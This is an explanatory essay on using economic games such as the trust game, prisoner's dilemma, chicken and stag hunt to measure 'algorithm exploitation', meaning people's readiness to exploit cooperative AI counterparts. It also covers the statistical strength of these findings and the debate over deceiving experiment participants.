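# Economic games as a measure of how people cooperate with AI

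## The games and what each one measures

An economic game is a short exercise in which two or more players choose between fixed options, and their combined choices decide how much money each player receives. Psychologists have used such games to study trust and cooperation since the 1950s, and behavioural economists rely on them heavily. In newer research, one of the players is an artificial intelligence. Researchers tell some participants that the other player is a person and tell others that it is an AI, then compare the two groups' choices. If people cooperate less with the AI, the difference is called the machine penalty. Researchers are interested in this gap because self-driving cars, telephone agents and other systems that act on someone's behalf have to deal with strangers, who can accommodate them or take advantage of them.

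### From a narrowed road to a payoff table

Take a road that a broken-down truck has narrowed, with two cars approaching from opposite ends. Both can get through if both slow down. A driver who expects the other to slow can push on and save time, which forces the other to brake hard. If both push on, both have to stop, and each loses more time than if both had slowed to begin with. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, use this scene to show how a piece of daily life becomes a game. One writes down the options open to each driver and then the result for each of them in every combination. With the points that the same research group used in its experiments, and the reader's own points first in each cell, the table looks like this:

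| | The other driver slows down | The other driver pushes on |
|---|---|---|
| You slow down | 70, 70 | 0, 100 |
| You push on | 100, 0 | 30, 30 |

Slowing down is the cooperative choice because both drivers get more if both slow down than if neither does. Game theorists call the other choice, pushing on, defecting. Each driver does better by pushing on, whatever the other does, but if both push on, they get 30 each instead of 70. A game with this ordering of payoffs is called a prisoner's dilemma.

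The game becomes chicken if the road is icy and two cars that both push on will collide. Then, if the other driver pushes on, giving way is less bad than pushing on too. According to *Social efficiency deficit deciphers social dilemmas*, chicken also became famous as a metaphor for the nuclear stalemate.

In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) ran both of these games and two more, the stag hunt and the trust game, with participants recruited online in the United States. All four were one-shot games, in which each participant played once with a stranger, so reputation and retaliation had no part in the decision. In a repeated game, the same players meet over several rounds and can respond to earlier moves. Participants chose between a solid and a hollow star rather than options labelled "cooperate" and "defect". Each point was worth two cents.

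The stag hunt is named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a hare alone. In the version Karpus and colleagues used, two cooperators get 100 points each and a player who cooperates alone gets nothing. A defector gets 50 points either way, so a participant who defected had no reason to care what the counterpart did. In the usual stag hunt, as *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* describes it, a defector earns more against a cooperator than against another defector.

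In the trust game, the players move in turn. The first player can stop at once, which leaves both with 30 points, or cooperate and let the second player decide the outcome. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and 100 for themselves with 0 for the first player. The game goes back to *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe, 1995). In that experiment, each player received $10, the researchers tripled whatever the first player sent, and the second player decided how much to return. According to EconPort's handbook page on the experiment, which has the same title, 30 of the 32 first players sent something, and the average amount sent was $5.16.

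### When cooperating pays

Let p be a participant's estimate of the chance that the counterpart will cooperate. A participant who cares only about average earnings cooperates when doing so earns more points on average than defecting, which can be worked out for each game in a line or two of arithmetic.

In the trust game, the first player gets 30 by stopping. Cooperating yields 70 if the counterpart returns the trust and nothing otherwise, so its expected payoff is 70p, where p is the probability that the counterpart returns the trust. Cooperating has the higher expected payoff when p is above 3/7, or about 0.43.

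In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating is again worth 70p. Defecting is worth 100p + 30(1 − p) = 70p + 30, which is 30 points more whatever the player believes about the counterpart.

In chicken, cooperating brings an expected 70p + 20(1 − p), or 50p + 20, and defecting brings 100p, so cooperating has the higher expected payoff only when p is below 0.4. In the stag hunt, cooperating brings an expected 100p and defecting brings a certain 50, so cooperating is better when p is above 0.5.

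| Game | Both cooperate | You cooperate, counterpart defects | You defect, counterpart cooperates | Both defect | Cooperating pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 70, 70 | 0, 100 | 30, 30 | 30, 30 | if p > 3/7 |
| Trust, second player | 70, 70 | no choice to make | 100, 0 | no choice to make | never |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 70, 70 | 0, 100 | 100, 0 | 30, 30 | never |
| Chicken | 70, 70 | 20, 100 | 100, 20 | 0, 0 | if p < 0.4 |
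| Stag hunt | 100, 100 | 0, 50 | 50, 0 | 50, 50 | if p > 0.5 |

*Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* defines two terms that help explain why the thresholds point in different directions. "Greed" is what a player gains by defecting against a cooperator instead of cooperating too. "Fear" is what a player loses by cooperating with a defector instead of defecting too. Both are differences in points, not feelings. In the prisoner's dilemma of Karpus and colleagues, greed and fear are 30 points each. In chicken, greed is still 30 but fear is minus 20, because a player who meets a defector does better to yield. In the stag hunt, greed is minus 50 and fear is plus 50. If p is the probability that the other player cooperates, the expected loss from cooperating instead of defecting is p times greed plus (1 − p) times fear. Cooperating is the better choice when that sum is negative.

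All this assumes a player who wants only points, and people plainly want other things as well. First players in the 1995 experiment got back about fifty cents less than they had sent, on average. Ashraf et al. (2006), in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*, observe that trusting often does not pay in money and that returning trust in a one-shot game never does, yet people do both. One simple way to allow for this is to suppose that a player values each of the counterpart's points at some fraction of one of their own. A player who cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma gives up 30 points and the counterpart gains 70, whatever the counterpart does. Anyone who values the counterpart's points at more than 3/7 of their own will therefore cooperate, even with a counterpart they expect to defect. The second player in the trust game faces the same exchange. The thresholds are best read as the points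 at which self-interest starts to favor the other choice, and a participant's conduct reflects both where they think p lies and how much they care about the other player.

### What less cooperation can mean

Suppose a participant thinks an AI has a 0.7 chance of cooperating and a stranger a 0.3 chance, and cares only about points. In chicken, this participant defects against the AI, since 0.7 is above the threshold of 0.4, and cooperates with the stranger. In the stag hunt, the same participant cooperates with the AI and defects against the stranger. An experimenter who ran only chicken would report a machine penalty, and one who ran only the stag hunt would report the reverse, although the participant's opinion of the AI was the same in both games. Lower cooperation with an AI can therefore be a sign of mistrust in the stag hunt but of confidence that the AI will give way in chicken.

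Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is hard to interpret for a different reason. Defecting earns a player more whatever they believe the other will do, but beliefs still seem to matter to people, many of whom will cooperate only with someone who will do the same. Thielmann, Böhm and colleagues (2021), in *Economic Games*, point out that defection can come from lack of concern for the other player or from pessimism about what the other player will do, and that a single choice does not show which. Their remedy is to combine games. One variant of the prisoner's dilemma adds a third option, withdrawal, which gives both players a fixed middling amount. With the payoffs above and an illustrative 50 for withdrawal, a selfish player who puts p at 0.2 expects 44 from defecting and will withdraw, whereas one who puts p at 0.8 expects 86 and will defect. People who defect in the ordinary game but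 withdraw in the variant probably defected because they were afraid of being the only one to cooperate.

The trust game separates the two motives by having the players move in turn. The first player has to guess what the second will do, so the first player's choice measures trust, mixed with some appetite for risk. The second player chooses knowing that the first has cooperated, and can either take 70 and leave the other 70 or take 100 and leave nothing. In money terms, this is the position of a prisoner's dilemma player who is certain that the other has cooperated. Taking the 100 is exploitation, which means choosing the selfish option against a counterpart who has cooperated or is expected to. In the other games, a researcher can call a defection exploitation only by relying on what the participant said about the counterpart's likely choice. In the trust game, as Karpus and colleagues note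 in the 2025 paper, the second player's earlier predictions do not matter to the conclusion. The drawback is that some second players never get to choose. This happened to about a quarter of them in the American experiment, because the first player had stopped the game.

Even here, the second player's choice is hard to interpret for two reasons. The outcome of 70 each is also the best one the first player can get, so a first player who cooperates may be making an investment rather than doing a favour, and the second player may feel no debt. Karpus and colleagues designed a fifth game to address that objection. The other reason is that a second player who keeps everything takes $1.40 from a human partner, but in most versions of these experiments the AI's points went to nobody. "Exploiting" an AI in these games therefore does not by itself establish that the participant would have been willing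 to hurt anyone.

The stag hunt tests another explanation for the machine penalty, which is that people like to beat machines. In the prisoner's dilemma and in chicken, defecting against a cooperator earns more points and also leaves the defector ahead, so the wish for money and the wish to win lead to the same choice. In the stag hunt, a participant who defects against a cooperator finishes ahead of the counterpart, who gets 0, but earns 50 instead of 100. If people defect because they like beating machines, the machine penalty should also appear in the stag hunt among participants who expect the AI to cooperate.

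### Money, stated beliefs and the human comparison group

Researchers pay participants according to the outcome because anyone can tick a box to say they would let the other car through. Thielmann and colleagues argue that with money at stake, participants who want to look more generous than they are have to give something up to do it, and those who answer at random are likely to lose out. The sums are small. Karpus and colleagues paid 50 cents for taking part and up to $2.00 more from the game, and the second player stood to gain only 60 cents by keeping everything. Payment also makes sense only if participants understand the payoff table, so the group excluded anyone who could not work out the earnings in two sample outcomes. In the 2021 experiments, 2,713 of the 5,618 people who logged in failed the tests meant to keep out bots and inattentive participants.

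Choices alone don't reveal p, so the researchers also asked for predictions. In each of the four games, participants stated a choice, predicted the counterpart's choice and rated their confidence in the prediction from 50% (a random guess) to 100%. Half answered the prediction question before choosing and half afterwards, except for second players in the trust game, who all predicted first. The confidence rating can change which choice has the higher expected payoff. For example, a first player in the trust game who predicts with 55% confidence that the second player will keep the money puts p at 0.45. That is above 3/7, so cooperating has the higher expected payoff, even though the prediction alone would suggest defecting. In chicken, a participant who predicts defection with the same confidence should defect, although the prediction alone would suggest yielding.

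Karpus and colleagues did not pay participants for accurate predictions, because payment would have invited hedging. A participant who cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and expected the counterpart to do the same could have predicted defection instead, so that the prize for a correct guess would make up for a payoff of zero if the counterpart did defect. The drawback is that participants had no financial reason to predict carefully. The researchers answer that they elicited beliefs in the same way for human and AI counterparts, so carelessness should affect both groups alike. That is reasonable, but it would not remove a bias that arose only with machines, for example if people felt they ought to sound optimistic about technology.

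Interpreting how often people cooperate with an AI requires a human comparison group. According to Thielmann and colleagues, about 47% of players cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma when they face other people, but the figure ranges from 5% to 97% across studies, depending partly on the payoffs and on whether the players can talk. If 36% of participants in an experiment cooperate with an AI, we can tell whether that is low only if we know how often similar participants cooperate with a person under the same payoffs and instructions. Game theory does not provide this baseline either, since it predicts that purely selfish players never cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma.

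Karpus and colleagues also used the human pairs to set the AI's behavior. They first recorded how often people cooperated with each other in each game and each role, then had the AI cooperate with the same probability. The AI was a scripted agent, a counterpart that follows a fixed rule or draws its choices from preset probabilities. Since the AI behaved, on average, as the human players had, a difference in how people treated it could not come from a difference in its behavior. People who played with a person sometimes had to wait for one to arrive, so participants who faced the AI also waited, for either two or ten seconds, before the game began.

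### Three kinds of validity

A game can measure something precisely in the laboratory and still be a poor guide to anything else. This concern involves three separate questions, which researchers do not always distinguish.

Ecological validity is how closely an experiment resembles the situation it stands for. A driver at a narrowed road has a second or two to decide, can see the other vehicle and may end up with a dented car. A participant in the game reads instructions, passes a test and clicks on a star for a dollar or so. The two situations share a payoff structure and almost nothing else. Many economists regard this as a merit, because a game without handshakes, promises or faces lets them study trust on its own, and they can add these back one at a time to see what changes. But the game won't measure conduct on the road that depends on what it leaves out, such as the angry look that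 a driverless car cannot give.

External validity is whether a result holds for other people, settings and times. Karpus and colleagues tested this for the American results by repeating the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma in Japan, with the same instructions in translation and comparable pay. Participants in the United States cooperated less with the AI than with people, but this result did not carry over to Japan, where participants treated the two much alike. The games were equally artificial in both countries, so their ecological validity had not changed.

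A game has predictive validity if behaviour in it forecasts behaviour outside it. Karpus and colleagues forecast in their 2025 paper that, if the laboratory findings hold on the street, fully automated taxis should gain traction in Tokyo before they do in New York. They describe this condition as one of ecological validity, but the claim is a prediction, and it could come true even though clicking on a star is nothing like crossing a road. A written aptitude test can likewise predict how well someone will do a job that involves no writing. The dates on which taxi services grow would be a poor test of the forecast, since regulators and street layouts also affect them. A better test would record how often drivers, cyclists and pedestrians cut in front of automated taxis and human-driven taxis in each city, then compare the difference between the two rates in Tokyo with the difference in New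 York.

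## One-shot games against a scripted AI

The forecast about taxis in Tokyo and New York builds on nine online experiments with 1,975 participants in the United States, which Karpus and colleagues reported in 2021. Participants expected an AI to cooperate about as often as a person would, but they took advantage of the AI more often than they did of a person. The researchers called this pattern algorithm exploitation, meaning that people are more willing to exploit a cooperative machine than a cooperative human.

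### Mistrust or exploitation

Earlier experiments had shown that people cooperate less with machines than with each other, but not why. Karpus and colleagues tested two explanations, mistrust and exploitation. Other researchers had found that people distrust forecasting algorithms even after seeing them outperform their own forecasts, so participants might cooperate less because they expect an AI to play selfishly. Alternatively, people may expect the AI to cooperate and exploit it for extra money, because the things that restrain them with other people, such as guilt or an angry look from another driver, have less force with a machine. Both could contribute to the machine penalty.

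Because the games were one-shot, with no earlier moves to punish and no reputation to build, the two explanations lead to different results in different games:

| Game | If people mistrust the AI | If people are readier to exploit the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | less cooperation | no change |
| Trust, second player | no change | less cooperation |
| Prisoner's dilemma | less cooperation | less cooperation |
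| Chicken | more cooperation, if anything | less cooperation |
| Stag hunt | less cooperation | no change |

The second player in the trust game already knows that the first has cooperated, so mistrust can't explain a failure to cooperate in return. The first player can't exploit the other, because a first player who expects the trust to be returned earns 70 points by cooperating and 30 by stopping. Chicken helps separate mistrust from exploitation because mistrust gives people a reason to yield to the AI. In the prisoner's dilemma, both motives reduce cooperation, so the researchers had to use participants' stated predictions to tell them apart.

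### The first four experiments

The researchers ran the trust game, the prisoner's dilemma, chicken and the stag hunt between February and May 2019 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They told one group that they would play another participant, and the other group that they would play an AI being developed to weigh outcomes much as people do. Whether that description of the AI was honest is open to dispute. The researchers aimed for 100 people in each role with each kind of counterpart.

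| Game and role | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with the AI | Expected a person to cooperate | Expected the AI to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 73 of 98 (74%) | 80 of 103 (78%) | 56% | 55% |
| Trust, second player | 55 of 73 (75%) | 26 of 77 (34%) | 79% | 83% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49 of 100 (49%) | 36 of 101 (36%) | 59% | 52% |
| Chicken | 72 of 104 (69%) | 56 of 100 (56%) | 67% | 70% |
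| Stag hunt | 90 of 105 (86%) | 80 of 100 (80%) | 78% | 79% |

In the trust game, first players were as willing to trust the AI as to trust a person. Second players knew that their counterpart had just trusted them. When the counterpart was a person, they kept everything in 18 of 73 cases, compared with 51 of 77 cases when it was the AI.

Asking first players a yes-or-no question about what the second player will do is also only a rough measure of trust. A little over half expected the second player to return the trust, yet about three quarters cooperated. Of the 46 who predicted that the AI would keep the money, 31 cooperated anyway. Some of them may have been unsure of their prediction, in which case cooperating could still have had the higher expected payoff.

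In chicken, participants expected the AI to yield about as often as a person, with about equal confidence, but they gave way to it less. Among those who expected the counterpart to yield, 51 of 70 (73%) gave way to a person and 40 of 70 (57%) to the AI. Mistrust cannot explain this gap. Nor were these participants simply maximizing their points, because a player who is fairly sure the other will yield gets more points by pushing on. Whether they faced a person or the AI, participants who expected the counterpart to yield were somewhat more likely to yield themselves. Karpus and colleagues found the same tendency in nearly all of their games.

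Karpus and colleagues used the stag hunt to test the idea that people like beating machines. Cooperation with the AI was 6 percentage points lower than with people, a difference that chance could easily produce. Among participants who expected their counterpart to cooperate, 80 of 82 cooperated with a person and 72 of 79 with the AI. This gap is statistically significant by the one-tailed test the researchers used throughout (p = 0.038). They explain it by participants' lower confidence in their predictions about the AI. That is plausible, since anyone who cooperates alone in the stag hunt gets nothing, but lower confidence is itself a mild form of mistrust. Only seven people who expected the AI to cooperate defected against it, so the wish to finish ahead of a machine cannot account for a gap as large as the one in the trust game.

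Participants could also explain their choices in writing, and two raters sorted the answers. Those who cooperated with the AI gave selfish reasons more often, while those who cooperated with a person more often mentioned the benefit to both. Similar cooperation rates in the stag hunt may therefore reflect different motives, and one would expect people who cooperate with an AI out of self-interest to stop when it no longer benefits them.

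### Splitting the prisoner's dilemma gap

In the prisoner's dilemma, 49% of participants cooperated with a person and about 36% with the AI. The counts that Karpus and colleagues published can be used to estimate how much of this gap of about 13 points came from different beliefs about the counterpart, and how much came from people with the same belief acting differently toward a person and an AI.

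| | Expected cooperation | Of these, cooperated | Expected defection | Of these, cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facing a person | 59 | 42 (71%) | 41 | 7 (17%) |
| Facing the AI | 52 | 28 (54%) | 49 | 8 (16%) |

If the people who faced the AI had kept their own beliefs but acted on them as the people who faced a person did, 71% of the 52 optimists and 17% of the 49 pessimists would have cooperated, or about 45% of the group. The drop from 49% to 45%, roughly 4 points, is due to beliefs, since fewer people expected the AI to cooperate. The remaining drop from 45% to 36%, roughly 9 points, is due to conduct, meaning how people acted on a given belief. Changing conduct before beliefs in the calculation shifts the split slightly, to about 3 points for beliefs and a little over 10 for conduct.

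The part of the gap due to conduct comes almost entirely from people who expected their counterpart to cooperate. They were 17 points less likely to cooperate in return when the counterpart was an AI. People who expected defection cooperated with a person and with the AI at practically the same low rate, which makes sense if they were protecting themselves. By the same calculation, the whole gap in chicken is due to conduct, because slightly more people expected the AI to yield than expected a person to.

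There are two reasons to treat the split as approximate. First, the difference in beliefs may be due to chance. Karpus and colleagues (2025) estimate that the odds of expecting cooperation were 1.36 times as high with a human partner as with the AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.78 to 2.37, which is compatible with either no mistrust or a good deal of it. Second, some participants may have fitted their predictions to their choices. Someone who has decided to defect may find it more comfortable to say that the AI would have done the same, and exploitation would then be counted as mistrust. The researchers found that the order of the questions did not affect whether people cooperated, but it could still have affected their predictions.

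### The Reciprocity game

In the trust game, a first player who cooperates may be being kind or merely investing. Karpus and colleagues designed their fifth game, Reciprocity, to remove this doubt. It has three moves, and players earned stars worth 50 cents each.

1. The first player either ends the game or passes the decision to the second player.
2. The second player either ends the game or passes the decision back. Passing it back cannot earn the second player more than ending the game would, and it puts those earnings at risk.
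3. The first player either splits the stars, two each, or takes four and leaves the second player with nothing.

The second player is being kind by passing, since this gives up a safe payoff with nothing to gain. A first player who then takes all four stars is knowingly exploiting that kindness. The researchers did not need to ask players for predictions in this game, because passing at the first move makes sense only for someone who expects the other player to pass too.

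The experiment had 326 participants, and everyone who faced the AI was a first player. At the first move, 89 of 103 people passed to a person (86%) and 109 of 120 passed to the AI (91%). At the last move, 21 of the 49 people whom a person had treated kindly shared the stars (43%), compared with 11 of the 51 whom the AI had treated kindly (22%). Most people were willing to exploit a kind human, and more were willing to exploit a kind AI. The size of the gap is uncertain because so few people were at the last move, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 39 percentage points.

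After each game, participants rated how guilty, happy, victorious and so on they felt, from 0 to 6. Guilt differed most among first players who took all four stars in the Reciprocity game. They felt much less guilty if they had taken the stars from the AI than from a person. In the 2025 paper, Karpus and colleagues report that, across the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma, Americans who had exploited a person averaged 1.5 for guilt and those who had exploited the AI averaged 0.7. The 2021 paper's highlights state that people feel guilty about exploiting humans but not AI, which is too strong, since guilt was low but above zero in both groups. The averages may still understate the difference, because people who would feel very guilty about exploiting someone mostly do not do it, so those who exploited a human were probably the ones it troubled least.

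Guilt does not explain where the difference comes from. Karpus and colleagues considered whether participants treated the AI as an outsider. But people usually cooperate less with outsiders because they expect less cooperation from them, and participants expected as much cooperation from the AI as from a person. They also ruled out the possibility that people deliberate more when they face a machine. The explanation they find most interesting is that people see human cooperation as a sacrifice by someone who could have been selfish, but see machine cooperation as the result of programming. On that view, people feel they owe a cooperative AI nothing because it has given nothing up.

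A simpler explanation is that nobody received the AI's points in most of the experiments, so even a participant who cared about other people's earnings had no reason to leave the AI 70 points. A third of second players did so anyway, which is perhaps more surprising.

### How firm the results are

Karpus and colleagues compared cooperation rates using one-tailed tests, which check for a difference in only one direction, here less cooperation with the AI. These tests need less evidence to reach significance. When comparing two rates at the 5% level, the chi-square statistic must exceed 2.71 in a one-tailed test and 3.84 in the more usual two-sided test. A one-tailed test is defensible because the exploitation hypothesis predicts a difference in one direction, but it is most convincing when researchers have publicly committed to it beforehand. The group pre-registered its designs and analysis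 plans for experiments 5 to 9 but not for the first four.

Two of the results depend on the choice of test. The statistic was 3.67 in the prisoner's dilemma and 3.82 in chicken, both just short of the two-sided threshold. Both results would have passed it if one more participant in each game had defected against the AI. In the 2025 paper, the odds ratio for the American prisoner's dilemma has a 95% confidence interval from 0.33 to 1.01, which just includes 1, meaning no difference.

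The shortfall is partly due to sample size. With about 100 people in each group, a two-sided test will detect a true gap of 13 points only about half the time, and detecting it four times in five would take about 225 people in each group. Two separate samples also produced gaps of the same size, which supports the finding, and combining their test statistics gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.006. Evidence from elsewhere gives less support for a gap in the prisoner's dilemma. *Exploiting the machine* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025) found no difference in one-shot games in a Spanish laboratory, and the Japanese participants cooperated with the AI and with people at almost the same rate.

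The result for the second player in the trust game is significant under either a one-sided or a two-sided test. The test statistic was 26.08, and the gap of about 42 points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 27 to 56. The Reciprocity result, at 5.21, also passes the two-sided threshold. The evidence for algorithm exploitation is strongest in these two games, where participants knew when they chose that their counterpart had already cooperated.

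In 2020, the group ran Experiments 5 to 8 to test whether the wording about the AI had affected the results. The trust game had 422 participants and chicken had 214, all playing against an AI. Half read that the AI's earnings would go to the institution it represented, while the other half read nothing about how the AI reasoned. Participants again expected the AI to be no less cooperative than a person, and in the trust game they again exploited it. In chicken, more people cooperated with the AI than in 2019. Karpus and colleagues attribute this partly to somewhat weaker exploitation and partly to participants being more cautious and willing to cooperate in general, which they consider plausible during the COVID-19 pandemic.

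Caution would lead to more yielding in chicken, where two players who both push on get nothing. But these four experiments had no new group playing against people. If the pandemic made everyone more cooperative, cooperation with humans should have risen too, and only a group playing against people in the same months could have shown whether it did. Without one, it is hard to say how much of the change in chicken was due to the pandemic and how much to the new descriptions of the AI. The original gap may also have been partly luck.

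Only about a third of the people who logged in finished. Some failed the comprehension tests, and another 927 gave up or found no one to play with. The failure rate was 32% in the first four experiments, 51% in the next four and 70% in the Reciprocity game, which added a language test to keep out bots. Karpus and colleagues suspect that inexperienced workers and bots became more common during lockdown.

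Strict comprehension tests select people who are good at reading payoff tables and who may be more inclined than others to think of the game in terms of money. This does not by itself bias the comparison between human and AI counterparts, since participants in both conditions took the test, but the same rates may not hold in the wider population. Among those who passed, the researchers found no systematic differences by age, gender, religiosity or experience with economics, which is somewhat reassuring.

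Karpus and colleagues raise another concern about recruiting from Mechanical Turk, where a 2020 study found that workers favour one another. Participants in the human group read that their counterpart was another online participant like them, and may have thought of that person as a fellow worker. Part of the machine penalty could then be loyalty to colleagues, which a random stranger would not receive. Karpus and colleagues recommend repeating the work with people recruited elsewhere.

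### From stars to self-driving cars

The 2021 paper opens with a driver in a traffic jam deciding whether to let in a car from a side road, and asks whether it would matter if that car were driving itself with nobody inside. It calls its results a proof of concept and says that extrapolating them to the real world will take further research. LMU Munich's press release on the study, *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* (2021), went further, stating that drivers would let one another through but would refuse to do the same for a self-driving car. In chicken, the game that most resembles two cars meeting on a narrow road, 56% of participants gave way to the AI, a smaller share than gave way to a person but still a majority.

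The trust game, where the gap was much larger, corresponds to a more specific situation, in which the automated car has already stopped or slowed and the human driver can see that it has. Drivers are often in that position, so the comparison is plausible. But the driver can gain time without delaying the other car much, whereas a second player in the trust game gains 30 points by taking 70 from the counterpart.

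In LMU Munich's press release, Deroy warns that if nobody lets automated cars into traffic, they will cause jams on the side roads, and Karpus asks whether a polite car should become more aggressive to be useful. The press release also suggests that some accidents with self-driving cars may already be examples of algorithm exploitation, but it gives no evidence for any particular accident.

Guidelines such as the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, which thousands of researchers and business people have endorsed, ask developers to make AI beneficial to humans. Karpus and colleagues argue that if people learn that AI will always be benevolent, they may exploit it more readily. This seems plausible, and in chicken a player who is certain that the other will yield earns more by pushing on. But the experiments did not test it. The AI cooperated as often as people had cooperated with each other, and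 no participants were told that it was more benevolent than that. Participants who expected the AI to cooperate were in fact more likely to cooperate with it, although this may only mean that cooperative people expect others to be like them. A direct test would tell one group that the AI always yields and another that it yields about as often as a person, and then compare how often each group pushes on.

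It also matters who loses when someone exploits an AI. The institutional version of the trust game was a first attempt to test this, with the AI's earnings going to an institution. Participants still exploited the AI, but the paper acknowledges that an unnamed institution is not the same as a particular person. An automated taxi, for example, usually has a passenger, who arrives late if other drivers keep cutting in.

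## What participants are told about the AI

Participants in an online game cannot see their counterpart and know little about it beyond what they read in the instructions. Researchers comparing how participants treat people with how they treat AI have to decide how to describe the AI, and whether any of the description may be untrue. Most experimental economists reject untrue descriptions, while many psychologists accept them if the researchers correct them afterwards in a debriefing.

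### Why economists object and many psychologists do not

In *What is considered deception in experimental economics?*, Charness, Samek and van de Ven (2021) trace economists' rule against deception to Sidney Siegel, a statistician and psychologist active in the 1950s and 1960s. Siegel held that researchers must pay participants and that participants must believe what researchers tell them. The journal *Experimental Economics* does not consider studies that use deception.

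Some economists object to deception on principle, because they think it wrong to lie to volunteers. The practical objection is that paying people according to their choices works only if they believe that the choices lead to the payments described. Someone who suspects a trick may be playing a different game from the one the researcher is analysing. Laboratories also recruit repeatedly from the same lists, so a participant who discovers a deception in one study may doubt the instructions in the next, run by someone else. Hersch (2015), in *Experimental Economics' Inconsistent Ban on Deception*, calls this the argument from public bads. The researcher who deceives gets the data, while colleagues bear much of the harm, which gives economists a reason to prefer a general ban to letting each researcher decide.

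The psychologist Herbert Kelman wrote in 1967 that the growing use of deception was alarming but that many significant problems probably could not be investigated without it (quoted in *Deception in Experiments*, Hertwig and Ortmann, 2008). People who know that a study is about obedience or honesty may behave better than usual. Some situations also arise too rarely for researchers to wait for them. In *What Are Punishment and Reputation for?*, students believed they were interacting with others over a computer network, but a script simulated every partner. The researchers wanted each student to meet every combination of partner reputation and behaviour, and real partners would not reliably have produced them all.

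According to *On the (Mis)Use of Deception in Web-Based Research*, the ethics codes of psychological societies limit deception to studies of fundamental importance that cannot avoid it, and require additional safeguards. Some economists have moved toward a similar position. Charness and colleagues cite four conditions that David Cooper proposed in 2014 for allowing deception: it does no more harm than an ordinary economic experiment, the study would be prohibitively difficult without it, the researchers debrief participants, and the study is valuable enough to justify deceiving them.

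The two camps also disagree about what counts as deception. Economists commonly hold that telling participants something false is deception but leaving something out is not. Hersch considers it inconsistent to ban explicit deception while tolerating the implicit kind, and many economists seem to share some of that unease. Charness and colleagues asked several hundred experimental economists to rate how deceptive seven practices were, on a scale from 1 to 7. The economists gave the highest rating, 5.33, to using hired actors or scripted computers without telling participants. They gave the second highest, 4.78, to relying on participants to misread the instructions, for example by calling a draw "random" when the odds are 75 to 25 and the study needs people to assume 50 to 50. Researchers can do either without saying anything false. Students who had taken part in experiments rated concealed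 actors and computers lower, at 4.20.

### Whether past deception changes later play

Jamison, Karlan and Schechter (2008), in *To deceive or not to deceive*, tested the argument from public bads by deceiving some volunteers. At a laboratory in Berkeley, 261 people, mostly students, played a trust game over several rounds. In half of the sessions they played each other, and in the other half they unknowingly played a program that imitated earlier human players, which the researchers revealed at the end. A few weeks later, a different researcher invited everyone to what looked like an unrelated study, and 142 came.

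Jamison and colleagues expected people they had deceived to suspect that the next "person" was a computer, and so to cooperate less. In a prisoner's dilemma, 68% of the deceived group defected, compared with 65% of the others. In a dictator game, where one player decides how to divide $20, the two groups kept nearly the same amount. However, more of the deceived group made inconsistent choices between lotteries (9 of 65 people, against 2 of 77), possibly because they no longer took the research seriously.

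Deception may also have affected who came back. Among women, 43% of those deceived returned, compared with 66% of the others, and this difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Among men, 65% of those deceived returned, compared with 48% of the others. A laboratory that deceives participants could therefore end up with a different mix of participants even if no individual behaved differently.

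The sample was too small to settle the question. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in defection, calculated from the published standard errors, runs from about 13 points lower among the deceived to 18 points higher. That range includes an effect as large as the entire machine penalty in the American prisoner's dilemma. Rahwan, Fasolo and Hauser (2022), in *Deception about study purpose does not affect participant behavior*, report no difference in behaviour in a replication that lost only 8% of its participants between the two phases.

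Rahwan and colleagues ran two experiments, with 927 and 1,209 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where Karpus and colleagues also recruited. Participants reported coin flips or die rolls and could earn more by lying. Some read the study's true purpose and others a false one. In the second experiment, one group read that the study was about juggling clowns, a purpose chosen to provoke suspicion. The stated purpose had no reliable effect on honesty. But a false purpose is among the mildest deceptions, because it doesn't mislead participants about the payoffs or the other players.

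Evidence on suspicion supports the same conclusion. A team led by Max Krasnow compared suspicious and trusting participants across four common economic tasks. According to the Psychonomic Society's *To deceive or not to deceive*, their analysis found that suspicion was over 30 times more likely to have no effect on behaviour than to have one. The case for the ban on deception therefore has rather weak support from evidence on later play and somewhat better support from evidence on recruitment.

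Suspicion may still distort a comparison between people and AI, even if it hardly affects other tasks. In the second experiment by Rahwan and colleagues, only 11% of the workers reported never having experienced deception in a study, and false information about other people's roles was one of the two most common kinds. A worker who is told that the counterpart is a person may well suspect a bot. If a fifth of the workers told this suspected a bot and behaved accordingly, a true gap of 13 points would appear as about 10. Experiments with such participants would then understate the machine penalty.

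### Were the 2021 instructions deceptive?

Karpus and colleagues say they told participants about the counterpart "without deception". Everyone who faced the AI read that it was "artificial intelligence software that makes its own choices". Most also read that it was being developed to respond to the outcomes of its decisions much as people do and, for example, to be aware of the points both players could earn. The program actually made each choice at random, with the probability of cooperating set to the rate at which people had cooperated in the human group.

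There is a good case for calling this description honest. Participants knew that their counterpart was software, and no person chose its moves. Karpus and colleagues consider the description truthful because the program's behaviour emulated human behaviour in each game. Participants who took it at face value would have correctly expected roughly human rates of cooperation. They also received the payments promised in the table. By the usual distinction between omission and falsehood, the researchers only left out how the program worked.

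However, a program that draws from a fixed probability does not process the points at all, let alone recognise that the outcome depends on the other player. The phrase "being developed to" refers to the future, but readers would naturally imagine a system that already does some of this. "Makes its own choices" also suggests a process of deciding. The simulated waits made the two groups' experiences comparable, but they may have strengthened this impression, because participants could easily have thought the counterpart was doing something during the delay.

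The wording is better described as misleading than false. It most resembles the practice of relying on participants to read more into the instructions than is there, which economists rated 4.78.

If participants believed the description, the experiments measured how people treat something they think is an AI that behaves as people do. This holds even if the description was misleading, because people act on mistaken beliefs just as they do on correct ones. The finding is undermined only if participants disbelieved the description, since the experiments would then have measured how people treat a random device.

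Exploitation in the trust game persisted in 2020 among participants who did not read the sentences about sensitivity to outcomes, so those sentences were not necessary for the effect. The phrase about software making its own choices was in every version, so its influence is unknown.

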